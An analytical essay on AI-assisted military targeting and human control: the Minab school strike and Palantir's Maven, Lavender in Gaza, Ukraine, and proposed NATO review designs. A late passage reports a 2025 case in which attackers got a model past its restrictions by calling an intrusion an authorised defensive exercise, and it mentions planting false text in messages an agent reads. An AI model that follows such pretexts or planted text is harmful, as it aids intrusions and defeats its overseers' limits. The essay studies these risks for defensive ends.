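- 2018: The school has brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.
- 2019: An American intelligence analyst notices changes to the site and records them, but in a system with no connection to the main database that informs targeting.
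- December 2025: Dozens of people are in the courtyard, apparently playing.
- February 2026: The site enters Maven, still classified as a Guard facility, and comes out among the targets recommended for the first day.

According to Cohen and colleagues' sources, Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency. The mistake could have been found using public information. The Associated Press pointed out that online maps labelled the school and that it had a website, in coverage collected by The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026).

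A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building was "the intended point of impact", according to *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), published by YAC News, a campaigning site. The missiles hit their planned target, so greater precision would not have spared the school.

It remains unclear how much time passed between the two missiles. The mission found that they struck a brief interval apart, and that the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved. A photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) puts the gap at about 40 minutes. If that is right, someone watching the compound might have had time to stop the second missile, but nobody could have if the gap was much shorter.

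The mission also said the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The anonymous officials instead describe an old classification. Both accounts could be true if staff thought a commander was somewhere on what they took to be a single base. But checking what a building is used for is different from checking who is inside it, and the published evidence is stronger that the first check failed.

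### What part did AI play?

According to the officials, people had classified the site as military years earlier, when the school building was still part of the base, and AI did not mistake the school for a barracks.

Maven made targeting faster but also seems to have given some staff false reassurance. Staff used to need hours to list proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. Some staff at Central Command also expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. A Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

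The officials and Palantir could both be right. If nobody asked for Maven to check the age of its data, it worked as designed while staff relied on a check that did not exist. Staff seem to have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was current, which differs a little from the automation bias in most experiments, where people accept an answer the machine has given.

Palantir has since added a function that reviews the underlying intelligence again and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the function said it has already caught some, so at least some automated checking was feasible. The function might still have missed the error at Minab if it had no access to the analyst's note or a recent image.

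### Which human check should have caught it?

Staff had the best chance of catching the error during validation, when they check the evidence for a target. An analyst who opened a recent satellite image at that stage would probably have noticed the playground. Later reviewers were less likely to catch the mistake. A lawyer who receives a file on a Guard facility will ask whether attacking it is lawful, and a launch crew receives only coordinates. The Week, citing the New York Times, reported that in March investigators did not yet understand why nobody had verified the data several times before the strike.

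Central Command's civilian-harm team could have provided another check, but nobody from it reviewed the Minab site. Such teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, estimate who is present and suggest less risky ways to attack. The team's staff had fallen from ten to one, and the officials also described a decision to leave it out of planning. Review by the team was optional, though it had become routine in recent years. The Los Angeles Times cautions that the team might not have raised the alarm, but people whose job is to look for civilians seem more likely than most to notice a school.

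The UN mission judged the failure more severely, finding that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and had acted recklessly, "being aware of a substantial risk" of hitting a civilian object. The finding on verification is well supported, because recent images existed and it was feasible to check one. The finding on awareness is harder to assess. The United States did not respond to the mission's requests for information and meetings, and the mission needed only "reasonable grounds to believe", a lower standard than a criminal court's. According to the officials, an analyst had noticed changes to the site in 2019, but nothing suggests that the people who approved the strike knew of her note. This is a failure of tracing, because the people deciding whether to attack lacked knowledge that existed elsewhere in the organisation.

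### Old data or too much haste?

People have made the same kind of mistake without AI. In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had worked out its location incorrectly. The databases that should have revealed the error still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer raised doubts by telephone, but the strike went ahead. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that it was the only strike of the campaign that his agency had organised, so its staff were unlikely to have been rushing through a queue of targets. On this reading, the Minab strike was another clerical failure, and the use of Maven was incidental.

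The officials behind the American account emphasized haste more. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to settle the targets. Any large database contains outdated entries, which validation is meant to catch. If a headquarters rushes validation, more of those entries will be used to aim missiles.

One objection is that the database stayed wrong for about a decade, mostly when nobody was in a hurry, though nobody was about to bomb the building then. A better objection is that even a rushed headquarters could have found enough analysts to check its targets. Looking at one recent image of each of 1,000 targets for ten minutes would take 167 hours, which seven analysts could do in three eight-hour days. The check would catch only errors that are visible from above, and some sites might lack a recent image, but Minab had one.

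The evidence so far therefore suggests that old data caused the mistake, and that it went uncorrected because nobody made sure that someone checked again. Haste and misplaced trust in Maven appear to have made that omission more likely, but not inevitable.

### Gaza: a review of 20 seconds

Reports on the war in Gaza describe human review that was deliberately minimal. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, published Yuval Abraham's interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, software that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. They said that after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and judged about 90 per cent of them correct, the army let officers adopt the lists without examining why the software had chosen someone. One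 officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict who is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine every target independently. The two accounts conflict on what Lavender was, but they conflict less than they seem to on how targets were reviewed, because officers could have skipped an examination that the rules required. Without records of actual reviews, outsiders have only the statements of six anonymous people and the army to go on.

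If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Checking that each person was a man would have caught few of these errors, because a man listed by mistake would still pass the check.

The number of names doesn't explain the 20-second reviews either. At 20 minutes a name, the whole list would take about 12,300 hours, or 15 working days for 100 officers. An army with a large intelligence branch could have spared that many officers if it had considered the review important.

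The army's policy on civilian deaths mattered at least as much, because under it the army would have bombed family homes even if the software had made no mistakes. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. In December 2024 the New York Times reported separately that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. The army acknowledged it had changed its rules after the Hamas attack that day, but said it had followed the law.

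### Ukraine: fast detection, many reviewers

Ukraine also uses AI to find targets and shares them through the digital Delta system. Its defence ministry has said that software called Avengers spots about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in video. That averages about one detection every 50 seconds, compared with one strike every 86 seconds on the first day in Iran, but many separate units along a very long front handle the detections.

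In Ukraine, by most accounts, a person still approves each attack. Several conditions make it easier to judge a target well there than it was in Iran or Gaza. An officer can often watch the target on live drone video until impact. Most civilians have left the area near the front, so a vehicle there is more likely to be military. Shells have also been scarce for much of the war, which gives commanders a practical reason to refuse doubtful targets.

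How well the reviews work is uncertain, because the accounts come largely from Ukrainian officials, soldiers and suppliers, who have reasons to praise the system. Ukraine also gives drone units points for hits they prove with video, and units can exchange the points for equipment. The scheme leaves a useful record of successes, but units have no reason to submit footage of mistakes.

American targeting support for Ukraine resembles an allied network more closely than anything in Iran or Gaza. Adam Entous reported in the New York Times in March 2025 that American officers at a base in Wiesbaden supplied the Ukrainians with coordinates. The officers called these "points of interest" rather than "targets" so that an American could truthfully deny having passed on a target. The Ukrainians then decided whether to fire, which kept the decision with the state whose guns would shoot. But the arrangement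 also shows an ally choosing words that obscure its share of responsibility.

### Software, tempo and policy

In all three wars, the effects of the software, the tempo and the force's policy are mixed together, so critics and defenders can each pick the cause that supports their argument.

| Case | Software | Tempo | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab | Ranked a wrongly classified site; staff expected warnings from it | More than 1,000 targets in a day | Demand for an overwhelming start; civilian-harm team cut and left out |
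| Gaza, according to officers | Marked up to 37,000 people, about 10% of them wrongly | About 20 seconds a name | Officers could adopt names without seeing the evidence; high limits on civilian deaths |
| Ukraine | Finds equipment in video and shares it | Many detections, spread over many units | A person approves; rewards for proven hits |

Each cause suggests its own test. For the software, the test is whether the same staff, with the same deadline and orders, would have struck the school without Maven. They would have had the same wrong classification, but somebody might have opened the file during the hours staff once spent on such lists. For tempo, the test is whether a later deadline would have saved the school, which would have required staff to use the extra time to look again. For policy, the test is whether ten civilian-harm specialists would have prevented the strike, given that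 the single specialist had no part in the review.

The Pentagon's cuts are the easiest of the three to separate out, because they began a year before the war. The Pentagon drew up its civilian-protection plan after a missile strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives, seven of them children, as ProPublica recounts. In February 2025, two senior officials proposed major changes to the plan. Hegseth had still announced no decision by April 2026, according to an evaluation by the Pentagon's inspector general, DoD OIG (2026). Yet by then the department had stopped funding the plan's data platform, its steering committee no longer met, and many of the specialists had left or moved to other work. One regional command had shed most of its civilian-protection staff by March 2025. Because no decision was announced, it is also hard to say who should be held responsible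 for the result.

Top commanders had unanimously opposed the cuts when the Pentagon polled them, according to ProPublica reporting discussed in NHPR's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026). So the cuts were a choice by political leaders, not something that Palantir's software or Iran's missiles forced on them. The inspector general also found that the plan was behind schedule before the cuts, partly because offices could not hire qualified people. The plan was never fully implemented, so nobody can be sure that it would have protected the school.

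### Records that could tell the causes apart

Outsiders would need several kinds of record, most of which a headquarters that uses Maven probably already has:

- The history of the Minab file, with the date of the newest image anyone opened and the name of the office that last confirmed the classification. This would show whether validation failed or never took place.
- Maven's logs, including what it ranked, which warnings it could give and how long each reviewer had the evidence open. These would test the claim that staff relied on it too much.
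- Daily numbers of proposals, reviewers, refusals and confirmed mistakes. If mistakes per 1,000 targets were no more common on the first day than in quieter weeks, tempo would look less guilty.
- The orders that set the deadline, the limits on civilian harm and the role of the civilian-harm team. These would show what leaders had decided before any reviewer sat down.
- The launch and impact times of the two missiles, which would settle whether anyone could have stopped the second.

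Some of this information would help an enemy, but the total number of refusals per day would reveal very little. Congress could also examine the secret parts in closed session.

In March, Hegseth promised to share the truth about Minab once investigators had found it. They had nearly finished their report months before the autumn, according to the officials. Lawmakers demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Hegseth's advisers were telling staff that the Pentagon would hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). As of 22 November, the Pentagon had not named the causes, according to 72news.ru. A House bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the armed services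 committee within 30 days of completing it. But the 30 days start only when the Pentagon calls the investigation complete, and in October the Pentagon was still describing the investigation as ongoing.

### How much does this say about NATO?

These wars are weak evidence about how human review would work in an alliance of 32 states. In Gaza, one state chose and attacked the targets. In the war with Iran, two states did, and the published accounts of Minab describe only American staff. No ally's representative held a red card, the power to refuse a strike on their government's behalf.

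A second government might have saved the school if its staff had checked a map. But they might also have trusted the American classification, as the Dutch trusted American intelligence at Hawija. NATO also has more places where a correction can get lost. The analyst's 2019 note failed to pass between two systems belonging to the same country. In NATO, a similar note might also have to cross a border and satisfy another state's disclosure rules.

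The circumstances of a NATO war would probably differ too. The United States and Israel chose the day of their attack and could prepare for it. NATO plans mainly to defend its members, so its officers would face more incoming missiles and moving launchers, and the enemy's actions would determine how long they had to decide. They might also have to strike targets on an ally's territory, with that ally's consent.

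No one can calculate an error rate from Minab, because other mistakes among the 13,000 targets may have gone unnoticed. Journalists and the UN investigated this strike because it killed so many children. A missile that destroyed an empty warehouse on equally bad information would have drawn little attention.

The war still matters to NATO because American forces would probably bring their own Maven, targeting databases and review habits to an allied operation. Allied governments therefore have good reason to ask for the Minab findings and whether NATO Maven has received the check that Palantir added afterwards. Some allies attended a symposium on civilian harm at Central Command's headquarters in October, while the Pentagon was still withholding its report on the school.

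## How could control be kept when there is no time to review every case in full?

A headquarters that can't spend 20 minutes on each of 1,000 proposals a day has to spend less time on some of them, or do part of the judging before they arrive. Soldiers, officials and researchers have suggested several ways to do this. Most protect some of the five conditions of meaningful control (time, information, competence, power to refuse and answerability) but weaken others.

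### Limits agreed in advance

Air-defence crews have worked with limits set in advance for decades, because an incoming missile leaves no time for discussion. On ships with Aegis, an American air-defence system that several allied navies also use, the crew can write rules about which objects the system may engage, based on features such as speed, altitude and direction. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), one rule can make the system wait for a person's command, while another can let it fire unless somebody stops it. This may be why Scherrenburg, in *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, a paper published by NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence, uses missile defence as an example both of systems that fire by themselves and of systems in which an operator makes the final decision.

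A similar limit for launchers on land might allow attacks on any vehicle that radar has just detected firing a missile, inside a marked area without villages, between midnight and 6 a.m., with a maximum of ten attacks before the permission expires. Ministers and lawyers could debate these terms for weeks before the rule is used, and a named commander would be answerable for activating it. However, nobody would examine the particular vehicle or check whether a family had fled into the area since staff marked it. The expiry time and the cap on attacks would limit the harm from such mistakes but wouldn't prevent them.

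These limits suit air targets better than ground targets. Few civilian objects fly like a ballistic missile, but a timber lorry under netting can look like a launcher. Friendly fire still happens in the air, though. Patriot crews shot down two friendly jets in 2003, and CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* reports that Kuwaiti friendly fire forced an American pilot to eject in 2026.

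Hart wants NATO to be able to adjust its limits through what he calls a "command rheostat". Commanders would keep tight control over strikes on strategic targets that might bring nuclear war closer, but let forces engage enemy artillery and missile systems immediately, in some cases with no direct human involvement. Tollast and colleagues expect junior and mid-level commanders to approve most strikes in a large war. They tell ministers to get used to the risk, or at least to set more precise limits. Precise limits seem better, because vague ones leave junior commanders guessing what their government would accept. But ministers may be reluctant to delegate at all. One British official told Tollast and colleagues that the damage from a strike appears on social media at once, "leading to demands of accountability from ministers".

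### Review graded by risk

Scherrenburg argues that how much a commander hands over to machines should depend on the impact of the decision at that moment. A headquarters could apply the same idea to review time and spend longest on the proposals where a mistake would do most harm. It could also send those proposals to its most competent people. Assume that it sorts 1,000 daily proposals like this:

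| Group | Proposals | Minutes each | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 5 | 58 |
| Intermediate | 250 | 20 | 83 |
| Hard | 50 | 120 | 100 |
| Total (rounded) | 1,000 | | 242 |

Spending 20 minutes on every proposal would take 333 hours. The graded scheme would take 92 hours less, while giving each of the 50 hard cases two hours. If reviewers were busy 70 per cent of the time, the headquarters would need 15 on shift instead of 20.

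Now suppose that 2 per cent of the proposals in the routine group are really hard cases. That is 14 proposals, or 22 per cent of all 64 hard cases. Each gets 5 minutes of review instead of two hours, which is less than the 20 minutes it would have had under the flat rule.

Control therefore depends largely on the sorting rule. A hurried staff might well have put the school in Minab in the routine group, because analysts had classified it years before as a fixed military site. A rule that also took into account the age of the evidence would have put it in a slower group. Staff who sort only by type of target will tend to miss cases where the target has been misidentified.

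Who sets the sorting rule matters just as much. Suppose a headquarters short of reviewers widens the definition of "routine" so that 150 intermediate proposals qualify. The daily workload would fall from 242 hours to 204. Nobody would have ordered reviewers to hurry or approved a doubtful strike, and an allied government might never hear about the change. Scherrenburg raises a similar problem with software that filters data for commanders, asking "Who decides what selection is used?" In NATO, the plan's matrix already records who may approve which attacks. Member governments could insist that the sorting rule go into the same document, so that a staff officer or a supplier's engineer can't change it alone.

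A random audit would help to check the rule. If reviewers pulled 35 of the 700 routine proposals each day and spent 20 minutes on each, the extra work would come to about nine hours. On roughly half of all days, the sample would contain none of the 14 misplaced cases, so the audit would catch few of them. Over a month, it would still give a fair estimate of the error rate, which could be used to correct the rule.

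### Putting human judgement earlier

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), published by the US National Defense University, proposes a model called Synthesized Command and Control. People would intervene throughout the process, not only at the end, when software has already framed the choice. Human checkpoints would be compulsory when a situation crosses a defined escalation threshold, people could question the system's outputs, and auditors could inspect its decision logs. Commanders would lower the system's autonomy for high-risk tasks and raise it, with safeguards, when time is short.

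In the launcher example, a checkpoint would put an analyst at the step where software merges two reports into one object. She would open both reports, see that they came from the same drone video, and separate them. Her check would preserve that information for everyone who handles the proposal afterwards. Now, the lawyer, the damage analyst and Ally B's representative would each have to think of checking whether the reports shared a source.

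Checking records when they are merged requires analysts, and the merging step may handle far more records than ever become proposals. A headquarters could limit the work by checking only merges that raise an object's status, for instance from "vehicle" to "launcher". The design fails if later reviewers assume the early check covered everything, or if the situation changes after the check.

Annett and Giordano's definition of meaningful involvement is worded too loosely. It accepts an ability to challenge or override outputs at the point of decision "or through upstream design authority", so an engineer's design choices months earlier could count as human involvement in a strike. They probably don't intend this reading, since they warn that judgement is displaced at the higher levels of autonomy, but a defence ministry could adopt it.

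### The strictest ally's threshold as the default

Allies have different rules about when force is permissible, and on a fast network there may be no time to ask whose rules apply. Oktenli proposes that each state, before joining a shared system, declare its threshold in a form that software can read. The system would apply the strictest threshold by default and record which one it used. If Ally A accepts launcher labels that score at least 0.7 and Ally B requires 0.9, both would see only vehicles that score 0.9 or more. Ally B's representative would no longer spend time on proposals that her rules exclude.

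Geopolitical Monitor's *A Question no Data Standard can Answer* describes a similar design in more detail, for weapons with some autonomy. Each state publishes a profile of what it permits and on what legal basis. Software compares the profiles and works out a "coalition floor", the most conservative level of authority that every participant can endorse. It recalculates the floor when a state joins, leaves or changes its rules. Different tasks can have different limits, so a strict ally need not delay missile defence.

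Strike orders in this design also need digital signatures from an agreed number of states. One signature is enough to intercept an incoming missile. In the article's example of a four-state patrol, two states must sign before an attack on a target from an approved category. Attacks on targets outside those categories can require unanimity. This gives states a real power to refuse, but the extent of that power depends heavily on how many signatures are required. Suppose that each of four states reviews every order independently, catches 80 per cent of bad ones and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of sound ones.

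| Signatures needed | Bad orders that pass | Sound orders that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of four | 59% | Nearly 100% |
| Any two of four | 18% | Nearly 100% |
| Any three of four | 3% | 99% |
| All four | 0.2% | 81% |

A single reviewing state would let 20 per cent of bad orders through. Requiring any two of four signatures is barely better, because a bad order passes if any two of the four reviewers are careless. Requiring three signatures looks like the best compromise here, though shared mistakes would make every row except the first less safe than it seems. The design also does not specify whether a person considers each signature or a government's computer signs automatically.

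National rules don't always fit on one scale. Ally A may require a higher detector score while Ally B requires a greater distance from schools, so the software has to apply both conditions. The scores themselves may not be comparable, since 0.9 can mean different things on different detectors. A rule may also be out of date. In a scenario from Mavračić's *Boundary Crossing*, three coalition drones fly near a legal boundary under three national rule sets, one of which changed 47 seconds earlier. He presents machine-readable rules as the solution because software can load an update in seconds, but this works only for drones that still have a connection.

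An enemy can exploit both the communication links between allies and the differences between their rules. In the Geopolitical Monitor design, losing contact with an ally reduces the coalition's authority to act, and restoring that authority requires fresh authorisation. This is sensible protection against a mistaken attack, but it also lets an enemy partly disarm the coalition by jamming its communications. Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* warns that visible differences between national rules show adversaries where an alliance hesitates. Allies would therefore have to keep their profiles secret. There is also a political danger that, if the strictest member sets the limit, planners who want more freedom could leave out that member, the ally most likely to object.

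### An AI that argues against the proposal

A contributor to War on the Rocks suggests using AI as a "live red team" to test each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. (In the armed forces, a red team is a group that attacks its own side's plans.) For the suspected launcher, the AI might flag that both sources are the same video, that no launch rail is visible and that there is a sawmill two kilometres away. This would give the approver information and a respectable reason to refuse.

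Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals are bad, and the critic objects to 70 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the sound ones. It will raise 130 objections, of which 35 are justified. Examining each one for 20 minutes would take about 43 hours in total, which is manageable. But officers will find that nearly three in four objections are wrong, and may begin to dismiss them. The other 15 bad proposals will receive no objection, which could make them look safer than they would without the critic. Some staff at Minab made this kind of mistake when they took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that its data was current.

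The critic also needs its own evidence. If it reads the same merged record as the approver, it will probably repeat any mistakes in that record. It would be more useful if it had the raw video and a civilian map and ran on a model from another developer, although different models often share errors.

The War on the Rocks article concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. It also describes a case that such questioning could not settle, in which a wanted commander is about to disappear but is also in secret contacts about a ceasefire. An AI could remind the approver of those contacts if it had access to them, but someone would still have to decide whether a possible peace is worth letting him go.

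### Links from the summary to the evidence

If every claim in a summary had a link to its source, the officer could click on "two sources" and see that both were the same video. The UK government's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026*, which tells companies what the armed forces need, already requires something similar. New tools for displaying targeting information must preserve "traceability of source information". Links keep the source information available and take up little screen space. The larger problem is disclosure, because a link is useless to Ally B's representative if Ally A won't release the video.

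People may also not click on the links to an AI summary's sources. The Pew Research Center found that when Google showed American users an AI summary in March 2025, they clicked on a link inside it in 1 per cent of visits. An officer approving a strike has more reason to check than someone looking up a recipe, but she also has many other proposals waiting.

Showing her the evidence first would be safer. She could watch ten seconds of video and say what she sees before the screen reveals the software's label. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that made people think before they accepted an AI's advice reduced overreliance more than explaining the advice did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a headquarters should expect complaints, and pressure to switch the feature off when the queue grows.

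### False proposals planted on purpose

Even when all five conditions are met, an approver might not examine the proposals. A headquarters could check this by mixing invented proposals with known flaws into the real ones and counting how many she catches. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for years. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and afterwards notifies the screener that it was a test.

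Planting mistakes may also keep reviewers alert. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had found that people are more likely to miss an object when it is rare. In 2007 they reported that short bursts of practice with frequent objects and feedback helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. Planted mistakes would have part of the same effect by making errors less rare.

Reviewing 20 planted proposals a day, at 20 minutes each, would take about seven hours of staff time daily. After five days the headquarters would have 100 results. If its reviewers caught 80, it could be fairly confident that their true catch rate for such flaws was between 72 and 88 per cent. Judging one reviewer would take much longer. With 60 reviewers, each would see a planted proposal about once every three days, so it would take three months to collect 30 results for each person.

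Somebody could approve an invented target, and a battery could then fire at whatever is there. A separate lock must stop the order after approval, and engineers would need to test that lock before any false target is planted. False targets must also stay out of the common picture, or another ally may act on them. Reviewers could start to mistake a strange but real launcher for a test. Organisers can also plant only the mistakes they think of. If they plant only wrong coordinates, for example, they will not learn how well staff notice omissions.

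### Logs and practised refusals

Logs protect answerability, but each state on a shared network wants to keep its own log secret. The Geopolitical Monitor design handles this with hashes, which are short strings of characters calculated from a text. In practice, nobody can recover the text from its hash, and changing one word produces a different hash. When Ally A passes on its drone video, it publishes a hash of its log entry. If investigators later obtain the entry, they can recalculate the hash to see whether anyone has altered the entry.

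This would stop a state from quietly rewriting its records after a disaster, but it can't show that the original entry was true or make the state hand it over. The Dutch commission on Hawija could have confirmed that an American file existed without learning why analysts chose the target. Britain is still looking for a good way to keep such records, since the Challenge Book asks companies how to create "robust and trustworthy records of decisions" quickly.

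Allies need practice in refusing as much as they need written rules for it. Oktenli wants them to rehearse disagreement over thresholds in coalition exercises. The organisers could give Ally B's representative a target that her country's rules forbid, and time how long her refusal takes to reach the guns. They could also watch whether the software simply offers Ally C's battery and whether the commander asks why Ally B refused. Such a rehearsal protects the power to refuse, but it takes some exercise time and causes some diplomatic embarrassment. Its weakness is that the officer risks nothing by giving a scripted refusal, so she will learn more from how her superiors treat the first unscripted one.

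### "Automation by default, human by exception"

Britain has openly debated how far to take such designs. Its Digital Targeting Web is meant to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces. POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology, describes it as a series of interconnected systems. In slides for a meeting with industry in March 2026, the organisers' principles included "automation by default, human by exception" and "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it."

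Tollast and colleagues, who quote the slides, say the principle about tempo is based on a misunderstanding of what safeguards are for, and compare it to expecting friction to speed up a moving object. Legal reviews and technical checks add steps that take time, even when software carries out some of them.

Many of the practitioners they interviewed disagreed. They often argued that Britain's enemies don't feel bound by such rules, so slowing down for them creates an unacceptable risk. Policy officials were milder, saying they wanted more speed and capacity "while maintaining quality". A senior policymaker said that modern targeting policy was not fundamentally new.

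An anonymous reader who described himself as a former infantry officer offered a more charitable reading of the principle in a comment under a UK Defence Journal report on the dispute. He suggested that the team wants to keep today's checks and make each of them faster. He was worried about the opposite problem, because in his experience superiors who can see more data leave less to the people on the spot. On his first tour he could engage an identified enemy on his own authority, but on a later tour, in a more senior post, he had to ask permission to authorise a warning shot.

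Tollast and colleagues are right about any check made during the cycle, but they slightly overstate their case. Some safeguards can save time. Software can look up a national caveat faster than someone can search a spreadsheet, and a category of target that lawyers cleared in January needs less legal work in June. But the slides say that safeguards must save time, and by that standard a safeguard would have failed if it found a school and stopped the strike, as it has to.

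Tollast and colleagues note that an enemy can broadcast false radio and radar signals to attract fire, so a check can save scarce missiles as well as civilians. This weakens the argument about ruthless enemies. The argument still supports dropping checks that catch nothing, but a ministry would need figures to identify them. RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* had already criticised the lack of measures of the project's outcomes in October 2025. The slides did contain one kind of measure, a goal of striking or finding a certain number of targets in a certain time.

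What "human by exception" means in practice depends on who defines an exception. In the worked example, it could mean that nobody looks at the 700 routine proposals. That would save another 58 hours a day, but the 14 misplaced hard cases would get no review instead of five minutes. If the phrase applies to copying coordinates between systems, few people would object. The Challenge Book doesn't make clear which is meant. It tells companies to "Assume automation; prove trust", and it requires humans to remain in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". The ministry presumably meant that the AI should augment and the humans decide, but as written, the humans augment and the AI decides. A contractor could build either system and claim to have met the requirement.

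### When the assistant can also act

In all these designs, the software proposes an action and waits for a person to decide, but an AI agent can carry out steps itself. In a paper on cyber defence, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) distinguish ordinary automation, which executes actions that people approved beforehand, from agents, which assess a situation and choose among several permitted responses, possibly within milliseconds.

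Britain's plans already include software that takes small actions on its own. In one of the Challenge Book's scenarios, AI redirects drones by itself, and in another, allies' systems share data autonomously. Neither action is an attack. But suppose an agent moves the drone away from the wooded track because another task has higher priority, sends the old image to Ally B and marks the vehicle as confirmed. Each step might be within the agent's permissions. Although the approver can still refuse, the steps together leave her with a firmer label, no way to look again and much less reason to say no.

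An agent may also overstep its permissions, because people can persuade it to ignore its restrictions. Oktenli, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, describes a 2025 case in which attackers got past a model's restrictions by telling it that it was running an authorised defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work in an intrusion against about thirty organisations, and people stepped in at only a few points. An enemy could try the same on a command network by planting false text in a message that the agent will read.

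Oktenli concludes that the check on an agent's authority must be outside the model, where argument can't change it. The agent would have to pause before a serious action and abort if authorisation didn't arrive in time. It could gather more sensor data on its own, but a person would have to approve anything that risks irreversible harm.

This is a sound basis, and it protects the power to refuse better than an instruction to the model could. However, a check on single actions misses harm that builds up over a series, as with the drone, the image and the label. Oktenli recognises the problem, but a rule about a hundred actions is much harder to write than a rule about one. Aborting is also the wrong default when a missile is heading for a barracks, so missile defence needs limits agreed in advance instead.

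Permissions can also fluctuate. If an agent loses its authority when fewer than 80 per cent of its sensors work and regains it at 80, it will repeatedly lose and regain that authority as the figure wavers between 79 and 81. Another article for the Modern War Institute calls this "permission flapping" and recommends hysteresis, an engineering technique that uses different thresholds for switching on and off. A thermostat, for example, might turn the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. Similarly, the agent might lose its authority below 80 per cent and regain it only above 90.

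The simplest protection would be to give an assistant very few permissions. It could read the network and draft proposals, but not change a data tag, a score threshold, a no-strike list or its own log. Staff would lose some convenience, but they would know that a person had confirmed anything labelled as confirmed.

### Which designs has anyone tested?

Some of these designs have a long history in other settings, while others are proposals whose supporters report no trial.

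| Design | Closest use or test | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Limits agreed in advance | Air defence, over decades | Whether they are safe for ground targets near civilians |
| Graded review | NATO sends strikes with high expected civilian harm to a superior | How often a sorting rule misplaces hard AI proposals |
| Earlier human judgement | Analysts already validate targets before approval | Synthesized Command and Control as a whole |
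| Strictest threshold by default | Staff apply national caveats by hand | Automatic floors and shared signatures in a real coalition |
| AI critic | The checking function that Palantir added to Maven after Minab | How many errors it catches, and how many false alarms it raises |
| Links to evidence | NATO Maven's lineage tool | Whether busy officers open the evidence |
| Planted mistakes | Airport baggage screening | Whether they work, and are safe, with strike proposals |
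| Logs and practised refusals | Formal targeting records; red cards in past operations | Hashes across borders; refusals at the pace of AI |
| Authority check outside an agent | Simulations | Use on a military network |

The simulations come from Oktenli's own research. In *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, a funding proposal to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, he stated that no fielded system adjusts an autonomous system's authority in proportion to how far it can be trusted. He listed 13 simulations and four provisional patents, so he has an interest in the idea, and he was asking for money to test it on physical equipment. The US Air Force's Air University still treats the coalition version as a research problem. Its *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare* invites researchers to study how a fast multinational force could account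 for different national rules of engagement.

Allies could begin by planting mistakes in an exercise, where no battery is loaded, and measuring what share their own officers catch. They could then test whether that share rises when officers see the evidence first, have an AI critic or get two hours for hard cases.
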